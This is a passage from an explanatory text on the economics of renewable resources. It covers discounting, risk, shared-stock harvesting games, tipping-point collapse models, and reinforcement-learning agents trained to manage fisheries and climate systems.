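Average growth can be misleading when growth varies from year to year. Suppose a small fish stock multiplies by 1.5 in a good year and by 0.6 in a bad one, with equal chances. It grows by 5% a year on average, which is above a discount rate of 4%. But one good year and one bad year together leave only 90% of the fish, so a typical stock halves in about 13 years even if nobody fishes it. A few lucky runs keep the average up. An owner who compares average growth with the discount rate would leave these fish in the water and probably lose most of them.

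Growth that exceeds the discount rate in every year, good or bad, is not always enough to prevent exhaustion. In *On risk aversion and the theory of optimal management of renewable resources*, Mitra and Roy study an example that meets this condition when the stock is low. They show that although the best plan would always let a low stock grow if there were no randomness, with randomness the outcome also depends on how strongly the owner dislikes risk.

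A simpler case, with a fixed growth factor for each kind of year, gives some idea why. The stock multiplies by 1.1 in a bad year and by 1.6 in a good one, again with equal chances, and the owner has a discount factor γ of 0.95. Growth outweighs discounting even in a bad year, because 0.95 × 1.1 is more than 1. If the owner's reward is the logarithm of the catch, the owner leaves 95% of the stock after each harvest, and the stock grows every year.

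If the owner's reward for a catch of h is instead −1/h², very small catches are penalized heavily and large ones bring little extra benefit. This more risk-averse owner leaves only 83% of the stock, so the stock grows by 33% in a good year and shrinks by 8% in a bad one. If every year were bad, the same owner would leave 92% and the stock would grow by about 1.5% a year.

The owner wants steady catches, and takes more now because good years are likely to make fish plentiful later. In this example the stock still tends to grow in the long run, but a long enough series of bad years can reduce it to any size, however small. If the species has a minimum viable stock, it may then not recover.

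### Evidence from real fisheries

In 2007 Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn directly challenged Clark in *Science*. They modelled four fisheries: two tuna stocks in the western and central Pacific, and Australia's northern tiger prawn and orange roughy. In all four, profit was highest when the stock was larger than the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield. The University of Washington's press release on the study, *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), reports that fishing became unprofitable long before the fish ran out. Once stocks had reached their target size, boats could land the same catch, or slightly less, with 20 to 30% less effort.

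Fish stocks take very different lengths of time to rebuild. Grafton told the news agency IPS that four years of reduced harvests would be enough for tiger prawn, while orange roughy would need 25 to 40. Hilborn added that the approach works only where fishers have secure rights to a share of the catch, because a fisher who expects others to take the extra fish gains little by waiting.

The result for orange roughy is the most surprising because the species grows so slowly. Annala, Clark and colleagues, in a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, put its sustainable yield at 1 to 2% of the unfished stock a year. The example stock, at 1.25%, is within that range, and if fishing cost nothing, its owner would fish it to exhaustion at a discount rate of 5%. Most of the protection must therefore come from fishing costs that rise as the stock falls. But orange roughy gather in predictable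 places to spawn and feed, which Annala and colleagues say makes local populations vulnerable to overfishing. For crews that know where to find a dense group, costs may not rise much as the total stock falls.

Researchers then disagreed over how far the four cases generalise. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, argued that the fear of a private owner exhausting a stock had some basis, and that the limits to privatisation should be worked out fishery by fishery. Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton (2010) replied in a comment on the article that the most profitable stock may exceed the maximum-yield level even if growth is very slow and the discount rate is much higher than the growth rate. Grafton, Kompas and colleagues (2010), in *Maximum economic yield*, extended the analysis to several kinds of change in costs and technology, including cases where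 the discount rate exceeds the intrinsic growth rate. They found that the profit-maximising stock was a sustainable target over a wide range of values.

Both sides can be right about different fisheries. With logistic growth and costs inversely proportional to the stock, the best stock exceeds K/2 whenever the break-even stock is larger than:

Kδ/(r + 2δ)

For the example stock, the required break-even stock is 333 tonnes at a discount rate of 5% and only about 455 tonnes at 25%, which is five times the intrinsic growth rate. At the higher rate, an owner with a break-even stock of 460 tonnes would therefore keep more than 500 tonnes, while the owner in the earlier table, with a break-even stock of 100 tonnes, would not. The required break-even stock keeps rising with the discount rate but never reaches 500 tonnes. The reply by Kompas and colleagues is therefore sound for fisheries where fishing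 is expensive, but it has little bearing on those where fishing is cheap.

The two sides also disagreed about how the catch depends on fishing effort. Both wrote the catch as proportional to E^α x^β, where E is fishing effort and x is the size of the fish stock. Clark and his co-authors had assumed that α is 1, so that doubling effort doubles the catch. Grafton and his co-authors objected because their study had allowed α to differ from 1. Munro and Sumaila recount that Clark then proved that extinction is never optimal in this model if α + β is greater than 1. If the sum is 1 or less, extinction is optimal at some combination of prices, costs and discount rates.

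The reason becomes clear if an owner takes a fixed share of the stock each year. The cost per tonne is then proportional to:

x^((1 − α − β)/α)

When α + β is above 1, the exponent is negative and the cost per tonne rises without limit as the stock shrinks. When the sum is exactly 1, the cost per tonne is the same at every stock size. This is the case that Smith had assumed and Sinn had criticised almost 30 years earlier. The exponents that Grafton and his co-authors estimated added up to exactly 1 for one of the four fisheries.

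This undercuts the claim that fishing a stock to extinction could never be profitable, but it leaves open whether real prices and discount rates are near the range where it would be. The four models are stronger evidence about the best stock size under ordinary conditions than about the cost of catching the last few fish. Data on that cost are bound to be scarce, because few fleets keep fishing when stocks are that low.

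The discount rate seems to matter less than Clark's simplest model suggests, at least in the prawn fishery. Kompas (2010) found that the most profitable stock was much more sensitive to the price of prawns and the cost of fuel than to the discount rate. A fast-growing logistic stock behaves the same way. With r = 0.8, K = 1,000 tonnes and a break-even stock of 300 tonnes, raising the discount rate from 2% to 10% lowers the most profitable stock only from 643 to 618 tonnes. Doubling the price while keeping the discount rate at 2% lowers it from 643 to 566 tonnes.

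To test whether impatience leads people to deplete slow-growing stocks, researchers need to know those people's discount rates. These rates were largely unknown for reef fishers, so Teh, Teh and colleagues (2013), in *Time discounting and the overexploitation of coral reefs*, set out to compare discounting with fish growth in 48 small-scale reef fisheries.

### What free collection removes

An agent that collects fish at no cost and earns one unit of reward for each has no break-even stock. Each fish earns the same reward however many the agent catches at once, so it has no reason to spread a large catch over several steps. It also gets no reward for fish left in the water. Munro and Sumaila note that a public manager who values the continued existence of a species may hold back even if fish cost no more to catch when they are scarce, but a reward that counts only the catch leaves this value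 out.

Sinn's formula for the safe stock, (y/v)^(1/β), suggests that search time alone may not substitute for cost, even though an agent in a large simulated world needs more steps to find scarce fish. The value y is what a worker could produce elsewhere. If the agent has no other way to earn reward, y and the safe stock are both zero, so the agent may as well keep looking for the last fish. Search time protects the stock only if moving reduces the agent's reward or if something else is worth doing.

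A designer can restore the missing protection by adding a harvesting cost to the simulation. An agent with a γ of 0.95 exhausts the example stock when there is no such cost. If catching each tonne costs 100/x, where x is the stock remaining at that point in the harvest, the same agent leaves about 240 tonnes after each harvest. A trained agent that conserves fish in such a simulation may therefore be responding to the harvesting cost, and may give later rewards no more weight than an agent that takes everything.

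Physical limits on harvesting can also protect a stock. An agent that can catch at most 3% of the example stock per year cannot hold it below 400 tonnes, whatever its discount factor, because at that size the stock grows by 3% a year. This protection disappears if the agent becomes faster or a second one arrives. Two such agents can together take 6% a year, which is more than the stock's maximum growth rate of 5%, so they can drive it towards zero.

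## What changes when several harvesters share the stock?

Harvesters who share a stock have less reason to hold back than a sole owner, because the others will get a share of any later catch. Some models of shared harvesting predict mild overharvesting and others predict exhaustion. The outcome depends on how many harvesters there are, whether more can join, and whether they can punish one another for taking too much.

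### Open access

In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) summed up the open-access problem described earlier by saying that the sea yields no economic rent, meaning no lasting surplus of revenue over the cost of fishing.

The example stock, with r = 0.05 and K = 1,000 tonnes, shows how much a fleet can lose this way. Suppose again that a tonne sells for 1 and costs 100/x to catch. Yearly profit is highest at a stock of 550 tonnes, where the fleet catches 12.4 tonnes and earns 10.1 after costs. But each tonne then costs only 0.18 to catch, so another boat can make money by joining. Boats keep joining until the stock falls to its break-even size of 100 tonnes. The fleet then fishes twice as hard, catches 4.5 tonnes a year, and makes no profit.

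Anthony Scott recognised that a completely impatient sole owner would leave the same stock as open access, which does so even if every skipper is patient. If fishing costs nothing, there is no break-even stock, and boats keep joining until the fish run out.

*Harvesting the Commons* (Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, 2016) models entry as a two-stage game. Harvesters first decide whether to pay a small fixed cost to enter, and those who enter then choose how much to take. As the entry cost approaches zero, the number of entrants grows without limit and the total surplus disappears, because the very small damage each entrant does adds up.

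### The fish war

Closing the fishery to newcomers does not solve the problem. In *The Great Fish War*, Levhari and Mirman (1980) modelled two participants who harvest the same fish population, each taking account of the other's actions. The same reasoning works for any number of harvesters, and *Fish Wars* extends the model to many countries and to coalitions among them.

Let x be the stock as a share of its carrying capacity. If the harvesters leave an amount s, the stock at the next step is s^α, where α is a regrowth exponent between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the effort exponent in the previous section). Each harvester's reward is the logarithm of its own catch, and all have the same discount factor γ.

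Suppose that the value of a stock to each harvester has the form A + B ln x. A harvester who expects the others to leave y for it to divide between catch and stock chooses a catch c to maximise:

ln c + γ[A + αB ln(y − c)]

The harvester does best to take the share 1/(1 + αγB) of y. Putting this back into the Bellman equation gives B = 1 + αγB, so the harvester takes 1 − αγ of y and leaves αγ. For a sole owner, y is the whole stock, so the owner leaves αγ of it.

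With N rivals, each takes some share m of the stock. What the other N − 1 leave is 1 − (N − 1)m, and each harvester takes 1 − αγ of that:

m = (1 − αγ)[1 − (N − 1)m]

Solving for m and subtracting all N catches from 1 gives the share of the stock that remains:

αγ / (N − (N − 1)αγ)

This is an equilibrium because no harvester can do better by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. If αγ is 0.9, a sole owner leaves 90% of the stock, two rivals leave 82%, and four leave 69%.

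These differences compound, because a smaller remaining stock produces a smaller stock at the next step. The table uses a γ of 0.99, an α of 10/11 and a carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes.

| Harvesters | Share left after each harvest | Long-run stock before each harvest (tonnes) | Total catch per step (tonnes) | γ at which a sole owner would leave the same share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 349 | 35 | 0.99 |
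| 2 | 0.82 | 134 | 24 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 25 | 7.8 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.52 |

Four harvesters take a larger share of the stock than a sole owner and end up with less than a quarter of the total catch. The last column shows why rivalry looks like impatience from outside. Two harvesters with a γ of 0.99 leave exactly as much as a sole owner with a γ of 0.90. In general, N rivals harvest like a sole owner whose discount factor is:

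γ / (N − (N − 1)αγ)

A researcher who estimated discount factors from the state of a shared stock, and ignored the sharing, would therefore make patient harvesters look impatient.

Two assumptions prevent the fish war from ending in exhaustion. The first is the logarithmic reward, which makes a catch of zero infinitely bad, so nobody empties the stock. The second is that small stocks recover very quickly. The 17.5 tonnes that four harvesters leave behind grow by 44% in one step, while the stock in the logistic example never grows by more than 5% a year.

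### When sharing leads to exhaustion

Sorger (1996), in *Markov-Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, allowed for exhaustion by using a growth function of the logistic type and rewards that level off more slowly than a logarithm. There are n harvesters with the same discount rate δ, and each has a maximum rate of catch. If the stock is productive enough, the game has infinitely many equilibria in which some fish survive. In all the ones that Sorger constructs, the stock settles below the size at which:

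G′(x) = nδ

For a sole owner the rule is G′(x) = δ, so sharing the stock depletes it at least as much as multiplying the discount rate by the number of harvesters would. In the example stock, when fishing costs nothing and the discount rate is 1%, a sole owner keeps 400 tonnes, while two harvesters in these equilibria leave less than 300.

Sorger also found the exact condition under which it is an equilibrium for everyone to empty the stock as fast as possible. The condition holds if there are enough harvesters, if they are impatient enough, or if each can catch fish quickly enough. Catching speed matters because it lets rivals take whatever one harvester spares before the fish can breed.

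Both kinds of equilibrium can exist under the same conditions. In one of Sorger's examples, three harvesters with a discount rate of 10% share a stock with an intrinsic growth rate of 100% a year. Each can catch at most half the carrying capacity per year, and the reward is the square root of the catch. A sole owner would keep the stock at 45% of capacity. The three harvesters might hold it at some level below 35%, or they might all fish at the maximum rate and empty a full stock in about nine months. If two of them are fishing at the maximum rate, the third gains nothing by holding back. Sorger leaves open which equilibrium real harvesters would reach.

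For large populations, Dasgupta and colleagues find a sharper divide. In their main model, each harvester is too small to affect the stock and stops when another fish is not worth the effort. Catching a fish takes no more effort as the stock shrinks. Suppose each household sharing the example stock stops at 10 kilograms a year.

With 1,200 households, the total catch is 12 tonnes a year, slightly below the maximum sustainable yield of 12.5. A stock that starts full falls to 600 tonnes and stays there. No planner could improve on this, because every household already gets as much as it wants. With 1,300 households, the catch is 13 tonnes a year and the stock runs out after about 550 years. With 2,500 households, the stock lasts 63 years. A planner with a discount rate of 2% would instead let the stock fall gradually to 300 tonnes and then take 10.5 tonnes a year forever.

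Each household catches its 10 kilograms every year until the fish run out, so households can't tell from their catches that the stock is about to collapse. The safe case also depends on the initial stock, since 1,200 households would exhaust any stock that began below 400 tonnes.

The households' discount rate has no effect on any of these unmanaged outcomes. A household that spared a fish would notice no difference in next year's stock, so it has no future benefit to weigh. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that impatience should not be used to explain unsustainable harvesting when the stock's intrinsic growth rate exceeds the discount rate. That conclusion holds when there are many harvesters, each too small to noticeably affect the stock. In a fishery with two or four large fleets, each fleet's catch changes next year's stock, so its discount rate matters.

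### Restraint without memory

Rivals who react only to the current stock do not always overharvest. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, studied the same kind of game as the fish war and found that some equilibria involve no overharvesting. They also give an example in which rivals harvest too little. But the harvesters' rewards are always lower than what they could achieve together.

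A simple rule shows how this can happen. Suppose all harvesters take modest catches while the stock is above a threshold, and as much as they can once it falls below. Anyone who takes too much pushes the stock below the threshold and starts a rush to harvest what is left. If the harvesters value the future enough, fear of that rush keeps them from overharvesting. If the threshold is too high, they leave fish in the water that the group would be better off catching.

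### Restraint through retaliation

Levhari and Mirman assumed that each participant reacts to the stock and not to past behaviour. Harvesters who remember what others did can agree on a limit and threaten to abandon it if anyone cheats. Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, worked out when such a threat is strong enough. Cheating brings a single large gain D. From the next step on, the cheater loses an amount L per step, because the others retaliate. Keeping the agreement is better if:

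Lγ/(1 − γ) ≥ D, or γ ≥ D/(D + L)

Take four harvesters with the example stock and a cost of 100/x per tonne, and suppose they agree to leave 400 tonnes after each yearly harvest. The stock grows by 12 tonnes a year, which they catch for a total profit of 9.04, or 2.26 each. A cheat who fishes the remaining 400 tonnes down to the break-even size of 100 makes an extra profit of 161.4. In every later year, all four fish the stock down to 100 tonnes again and earn only about 0.02 each. Cheating therefore costs the cheat 2.24 a year, and the critical discount factor is:

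161.4 / (161.4 + 2.24) = 0.986

At a γ of 0.98, a sole owner would keep the stock at almost exactly 400 tonnes, but if the four harvesters agreed to do the same, each would do better by cheating. They could still sustain an agreement to keep a smaller stock, because a cheat would have less to take.

| Harvesters | Critical γ for leaving 400 tonnes | Critical γ for leaving 200 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
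| 2 | 0.973 | 0.939 |
| 4 | 0.986 | 0.969 |
| 10 | 0.994 | 0.987 |

Cheating becomes more tempting as the number of harvesters grows, because the cheat keeps the whole gain while everyone shares the later loss. In Hannesson's calculations, the stock grows by up to 20% a year and catching a fish from a full stock costs a tenth of its price. At most 2 harvesters can sustain the best joint plan at a γ of 0.90, 3 at 0.95 and 15 at 0.99. Raising the growth rate to 50% roughly doubles these numbers, because the group has more to lose from a depleted stock. Raising the cost to nine tenths of the price has about the same effect, because cheating is less profitable.

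Differences between harvesters make agreements more fragile. Hannesson found that if one harvester has somewhat lower costs than the rest, the number that can cooperate may drop to little more than two. The low-cost harvester can keep fishing at a profit after the others have to stop, so it suffers less from their retaliation.

The critical discount factor γ also depends on how much a harvester values one very large catch. In the fish war with α = 10/11, suppose the harvesters agree to split the sole owner's catch equally and go back to competing if anyone cheats. The critical γ is then only slightly above 0.5 for two, four or ten harvesters, because a logarithmic reward makes a huge catch worth little more than a moderate one and the model's fast regrowth makes a healthy stock worth protecting. An agent that earns one unit of reward per fish has much more to gain from a single huge catch.

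### What retaliation requires

Hannesson assumes that the others discover cheating after one period. This is easy in the example, where 300 tonnes go missing, but smaller thefts are harder to detect when growth varies. If harvesters expect 400 tonnes and find 385, the cause may be a cheat or a bad winter. Punishing every shortfall would eventually destroy the agreement even if nobody cheated, while ignoring small ones would let everyone cheat a little. Harvesters also can't tell from a count of the stock who took the fish. *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions* deals with this harder case, where harvesters cannot see one another's catches.

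Monitoring can be subject to the same incentive problem it is meant to solve. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that if checking someone else's harvest even slightly reduces a harvester's own payoff, no harvester has a reason to do it, although the group would gain if everyone did.

Retaliation also has to last long enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Hannesson shows that it need not last forever, but in a slow-growing fishery the minimum punishment can be very long. For the four harvesters who leave 400 tonnes, with a γ of 0.99, it is 130 years. This assumes the stock recovers as soon as the punishment ends. Rebuilding it from 100 to 400 tonnes would take about 36 years without fishing, which adds to the cheat's loss but also hurts the harvesters who kept the agreement.

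Such a long punishment may not be believable. Once the stock is depleted, all four harvesters would gain by forgiving the cheat and rebuilding it, and the threat of punishment does less to deter a harvester who expects forgiveness. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, examined agreements in the fish war that depend on past behaviour, including ones that would survive such renegotiation.

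A government can punish overharvesting in place of the harvesters themselves. *Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons* (Copeland and Taylor, 2009) models a harvester who obeys a limit if the expected penalty is at least as large as the extra profit from breaking it. The heaviest penalty is losing the right to harvest, and that right is worth less to someone who discounts the future heavily. Countries with many harvesters, short lifespans, slow-growing resources and weak enforcement end up with open access in practice, despite having rules.

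A learning agent's memory depends on what its designer lets it observe. An agent that sees only the size of the stock could still learn to react when the stock is low, but it can't retaliate against a particular cheat without a record of each agent's harvest.

### What patience can and cannot do

Raising every harvester's discount factor increases the stock in the fish war, but rivalry keeps the stock low even when nobody discounts the future. The table shows the long-run stock in tonnes before each harvest, with α = 10/11 as before.

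| Discount factor γ | One harvester | Two harvesters | Four harvesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 134 | 25 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 231 | 64 | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 349 | 134 | 25 |
| Approaching 1 | 386 | 162 | 35 |

As γ approaches 1, a sole owner's stock approaches 386 tonnes, the level needed for the maximum sustainable yield. Four equally patient harvesters leave less than a tenth of that. A higher γ makes each harvester value next year's fish more, but each still has to share them with the other three.

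Reducing the number of rivals can raise the stock more than making them more patient. If the four harvesters formed two pairs, with each pair acting as a single harvester and splitting its catch, the stock at a γ of 0.99 would rise from 25 to 134 tonnes. Making all four perfectly patient would raise it only to 35 tonnes.

Mitra and Sorger (2015), in *Noncooperative Resource Exploitation by Patient Players*, separated the effect of rivalry from that of impatience by studying a resource that does not regrow, such as a limited groundwater reserve. A sole owner who doesn't discount has no best plan, because spreading the resource over a longer time is always better. Rivals who don't discount still use it up quickly. If each harvester's reward is the amount it takes raised to the power 2/3, two harvesters each take about 38% of what is left at every step, together removing roughly three quarters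 of it.

The patience needed to sustain a shared resource depends on the setting. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Draining the Energy Commons* that four self-interested users would sustain a shared energy reserve at a discount factor (γ) of 0.95 but deplete it at lower values.

When harvesters can retaliate, a small increase in patience can have a large effect. Raising γ from 0.98 to 0.99 would allow the four harvesters in the earlier example to keep 400 tonnes, but it would not guarantee that they do. If each expects the others to fish the stock down to 100 tonnes every year, nobody gains by sparing fish, whatever the discount factor. Independent learners, which learn only from their own rewards and treat the other agents as part of the environment, could settle into this pattern if they all begin by overharvesting.

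## What changes when overuse can trigger a sudden collapse?

The stocks in the earlier sections shrink a little with each excess catch, so a harvester can notice the decline and stop. Other resources can collapse with less warning. A lake that receives too much fertiliser can suddenly fill with algae, and fire and grazing can tip a forest into savanna. A harvester of such a resource has to decide how much risk of collapse to accept, and even a perfectly patient harvester may accept a high risk.

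### A model with two states

Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018), in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, study a resource that is either prosperous or degraded. While it is prosperous, an agent can use it lightly, for a small reward and no risk of collapse, or heavily, for a larger reward. Under heavy use, the resource collapses with probability c at each step, and the agent gets no reward on the step when it collapses. A degraded resource yields no reward. It recovers with probability q per step if the agent uses it lightly, but never recovers under heavy use.

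This leaves two policies worth comparing. The cautious policy is to always use the resource lightly. The risky policy is to use it heavily while it is prosperous and, after a collapse, lightly until it recovers.

Let the heavy-use reward be 1 and the light-use reward be w. Barfuss and colleagues multiply all rewards by 1 − γ, so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of exactly 1. If P and D are the values of the risky policy in the prosperous and degraded states, the Bellman equations are:

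P = (1 − c)[(1 − γ) + γP] + cγD

D = γ[qP + (1 − q)D]

Solving them gives:

P = (1 − c)(1 − γ(1 − q)) / (1 − γ(1 − c − q))

D = (1 − c)qγ / (1 − γ(1 − c − q))

The cautious policy is worth w in the prosperous state, so the risky policy is better when P is greater than w. Solved for the collapse probability, the condition is:

c < (1 − w)k / (k + wγ), where k = 1 − γ(1 − q)

The table shows the collapse probability below which the risky policy is optimal when light use yields half the reward of heavy use (w = 0.5).

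| Discount factor γ | q = 0.2 | q = 0.02 | q = 0 (no recovery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.028 | 0.01 |
| No discounting | 0.14 | 0.019 | 0 |

Patience narrows the range of collapse risks that an agent will accept, but it rules out every risk only if collapse is permanent. If the collapse probability is 0.1 and the recovery probability is 0.2, the resource is prosperous two thirds of the time under the risky policy and yields an average of 0.9 per step while prosperous. The long-run average is therefore 0.6 per step, compared with 0.5 for the cautious policy, so even an agent that does not discount the future would let the resource collapse repeatedly.

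This agent can choose only between a low, risk-free income and a high income with interruptions, so unlike the sole owner of a logistic stock, it has no most productive stock size to aim for.

When recovery is impossible, the discount factor matters much more. An agent with a γ of 0.99 would accept almost a 1% chance per step of losing the resource for good in return for doubling its reward until then. With a γ of 0.9, it would accept a 9% chance.

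### Optimal, sustainable and safe

Barfuss and colleagues use the model to compare three standards for judging a policy:

- A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state.
- It is sustainable if every state that the agent keeps visiting has a value above some chosen minimum. They took this idea from the Brundtland report of 1987, which asked that development meet present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs.
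- It is safe if the agent ends up only in the prosperous state.

None of these properties guarantees another. The examples below use a q of 0.2 and a w of 0.5.

| Policy | c | γ | Minimum value | Optimal | Sustainable | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.3 | yes | yes | no |
| Risky | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | yes | no | no |
| Cautious | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.3 | no | yes | yes |
| Cautious | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.7 | yes | no | yes |

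The cautious policy in the last row protects the resource but yields only 0.5, less than the users need. The risky policy is never safe, however small c is, because a policy counts as safe only if it carries no risk of collapse.

The first two rows differ only in the discount factor, and the resource collapses equally often in both. The patient agent gives a degraded resource a value of 0.58, since it expects a recovery, while the impatient agent gives it 0.14. So greater patience can make a risky policy count as sustainable. This awkward result follows from measuring sustainability by discounted value, which Barfuss and colleagues liken to "weak sustainability". The measure is too lenient for a fishing village that cannot survive five years without income.

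Removing discounting does not remove the conflicts. All eight combinations of the three properties still occur when γ is 1.

To see how often the standards agree, Barfuss and colleagues varied c, q, γ, the light-use reward and the minimum value evenly between 0 and 1. In about 45% of cases, a policy either met all three standards or failed all three. In the most common of the remaining cases, a risky policy was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. These shares are weak evidence of how often the conflict arises with real resources, because half of the cases have a discount factor below 0.5 and half have a collapse probability above 0.5.

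### Fisheries, farming and climate

Barfuss and colleagues also made rough estimates for three real systems, treating one step as a year. For fisheries, they assumed about 20 years before a collapse, partly because Baltic cod were abundant from about 1970 to 1990. Their farming estimate draws on land degradation in the wheatbelt of Western Australia. The last two columns of the table below apply the earlier condition to their estimates, again assuming that light use yields half the reward of heavy use.

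| System | Years to collapse | Years to recover | c | Risky policy optimal below, at γ = 0.95 | Risky policy optimal below, at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries | 20 | 50 | 0.048 | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| Farming | 100 | 300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| Climate | 30 to 50 | practically never | 0.020 to 0.032 | 0.048 | 0.010 |

For farming, the risky policy is optimal at discount factors (γ) of both 0.95 and 0.99, because the collapse is so far off that even a discount rate of 1% a year gives it little weight. Barfuss and colleagues conclude that this policy is probably neither sustainable nor safe. For fisheries, the optimal policy differs between the two discount factors, and they reach no clear verdict. They place the climate near the boundary where the optimal policy switches between caution and risk. If heavy emissions would trigger a collapse within about 20 years, caution is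 better by all three standards (optimality, sustainability and safety), but if the collapse would take 50 years or more, the risky policy probably maximises discounted welfare.

These placements are meant only as illustrations. A single c and q cannot describe a climate with several interacting tipping elements, and in a real fishery the risk depends on how many fish are left. The reversal for fisheries is still informative because discount rates of 1% and 5% are both commonly used.

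### When several users share the risk

*Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and three co-authors, 2020) models several users managing a resource that can collapse. The users remember nothing about one another's behaviour, so they can't retaliate as the harvesters in the previous section could. Patience alone may still make them cooperate.

Barfuss (2024), in *Dynamic Interactions*, considers two users. While the resource is prosperous, a light user pays 5 units into a common fund and a heavy user pays nothing. The fund grows by 20% and is shared equally. If both pay, each gains 1. If only one pays, the heavy user gains 3 and the light user loses 2. If neither pays, both get 0. Each heavy user adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of collapse, and recovery takes about 10,000 years whatever the users do. Each user receives a penalty, here set at −5,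 in every year of collapse.

The next table shows what one user can expect, as an average per year weighted by the discount factor.

| γ | Both light | Heavy against a light user | Light against a heavy user | Both heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.66 | −2.50 | −1.45 |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.32 | −3.00 | −2.52 |
| 0.998 | 1.00 | −3.62 | −4.48 | −4.53 |

At a discount factor γ of 0.95, each user does better by overusing the resource, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. This is the tragedy of the commons. At 0.98, each user does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint and mutual overuse are both stable, and the users face a coordination problem. At 0.998, each user does better by holding back, whatever the other does, which Barfuss and his co-authors call a comedy of the commons.

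The tragedy regime ends at a discount factor γ of about 0.970, or a yearly discount rate of about 3%. The comedy regime begins at about 0.995, or 0.5% a year. Few governments or companies plan with a rate that low, so coordination is a more realistic hope than comedy.

Both thresholds are higher when a collapse would take longer to arrive, because an agent then has to look further ahead to take it into account. If the chance of collapse is 20% per step when both agents use the resource heavily, and recovery takes about 100 steps, the coordination problem begins at a γ of 0.67 and the comedy at 0.91.

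A milder collapse can make the comedy impossible. With a penalty of −3 in the original game, no discount factor makes light use the best reply to a heavy user. The heavy user will probably cause the collapse eventually, so the light user gives up 2 units a year only to delay it. If a collapse merely ended all income, as in the one-agent model, the tragedy would persist up to a γ of about 0.995.

The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy*, a summary of the 2020 study, explains that having more users also makes restraint harder. Each user bears the full loss from its own restraint but removes only a small part of the risk. At a γ of 0.98, when everyone else uses the resource lightly, the penalty needed to make heavy use no longer worthwhile is about −3 per user with two users and about −495 per user with 100. In large groups, the required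 penalty grows in proportion to the number of users, and the 2020 study found that it no longer depends on how productive the common fund is.

Patience helps little when users are too small to affect the outcome, as with the many small households in the previous section. It helps a city or a large state more than a single driver, unless the collapse would be catastrophic for that driver.

### What learning adds

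The table of values shows which outcomes are stable, but in a coordination problem, the one users reach depends on what each expects of the other. At a γ of 0.975, light use is worthwhile only for a user who thinks the other is at least 68% likely to be a light user. This threshold falls to 42% at 0.98 and to 7% at 0.99. Greater patience therefore makes cooperation easier to start, even at levels where it doesn't guarantee cooperation.

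For learning agents, early behaviour takes the place of expectations. The 2020 study traced agents trained by actor-critic learning, in which one part of the agent estimates how good each state is and another shifts behaviour towards actions that turn out better than estimated. If two agents both start by using the resource heavily, they learn that restraint brings little reward, and they may never both hold back for long enough to learn that it can bring more.

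The method comes from *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019), which derives equations for how such agents' behaviour changes on average. The equations assume that agents gather unlimited experience between one change of behaviour and the next, which removes the effect of luck. In two test games with changing environments, some learners settled into stable behaviour, others cycled, and others behaved chaotically. An equilibrium analysis alone would not show that learners might never settle.

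The assumption of unlimited experience is unrealistic here. Two heavy users in Barfuss's example would wait about 50 years for their first collapse, then 10,000 years before they could act on what they had learned. Real agents could learn in time only from a simulation or an environment that a designer resets.

*Ecologically-mediated collective action in commons with tipping elements* (Barfuss, Donges and Bethge, 2024) extends the theory and predicts social tipping points, beyond which cooperation sustains itself even though the users never interact directly. If this prediction is right, a temporary push towards restraint could have a lasting effect.

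### Early experiments with deep learning

The agents in these models deal with two states and can compare every option. Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, trained neural-network agents on two larger models of the climate and the world economy. The agent could take measures such as taxing carbon or subsidising renewable energy, and had to keep atmospheric carbon below a set limit and living standards above a set minimum. In the simpler model, it found safe paths that an earlier mathematical analysis had ruled out.

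In the larger model, agents often did nothing between years 20 and 60, which seemed harmless until carbon crossed its limit after year 100. They learned to act early only after many more rounds of training, and with further training their success rate fell again. Strnad and colleagues suspect that the agents' memory had filled with experiences from the calm later years and no longer held enough of the decisive early ones.

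One of the two rewards in these experiments gave 1 for every step inside the limits, and the other gave more for staying further away from them. Neither gave anything extra for overuse in itself. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn to foresee a distant collapse, but they don't test whether it would hold back when overuse increases the reward. Agents rewarded for distance always headed for a region where the system stays safe without further management. Some of those rewarded only for survival ended up close to the limits, in a region from which they could no longer reach the safe one.

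Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, gave their agent a reason to be short-sighted, because protecting the ecosystem reduced the agent's reward immediately and the benefits came later. The ecosystem deteriorated steadily towards a tipping point, after which recovery required conditions much better than those that had caused the collapse. They compared the agent with a fixed rule that exactly offset each step's deterioration.

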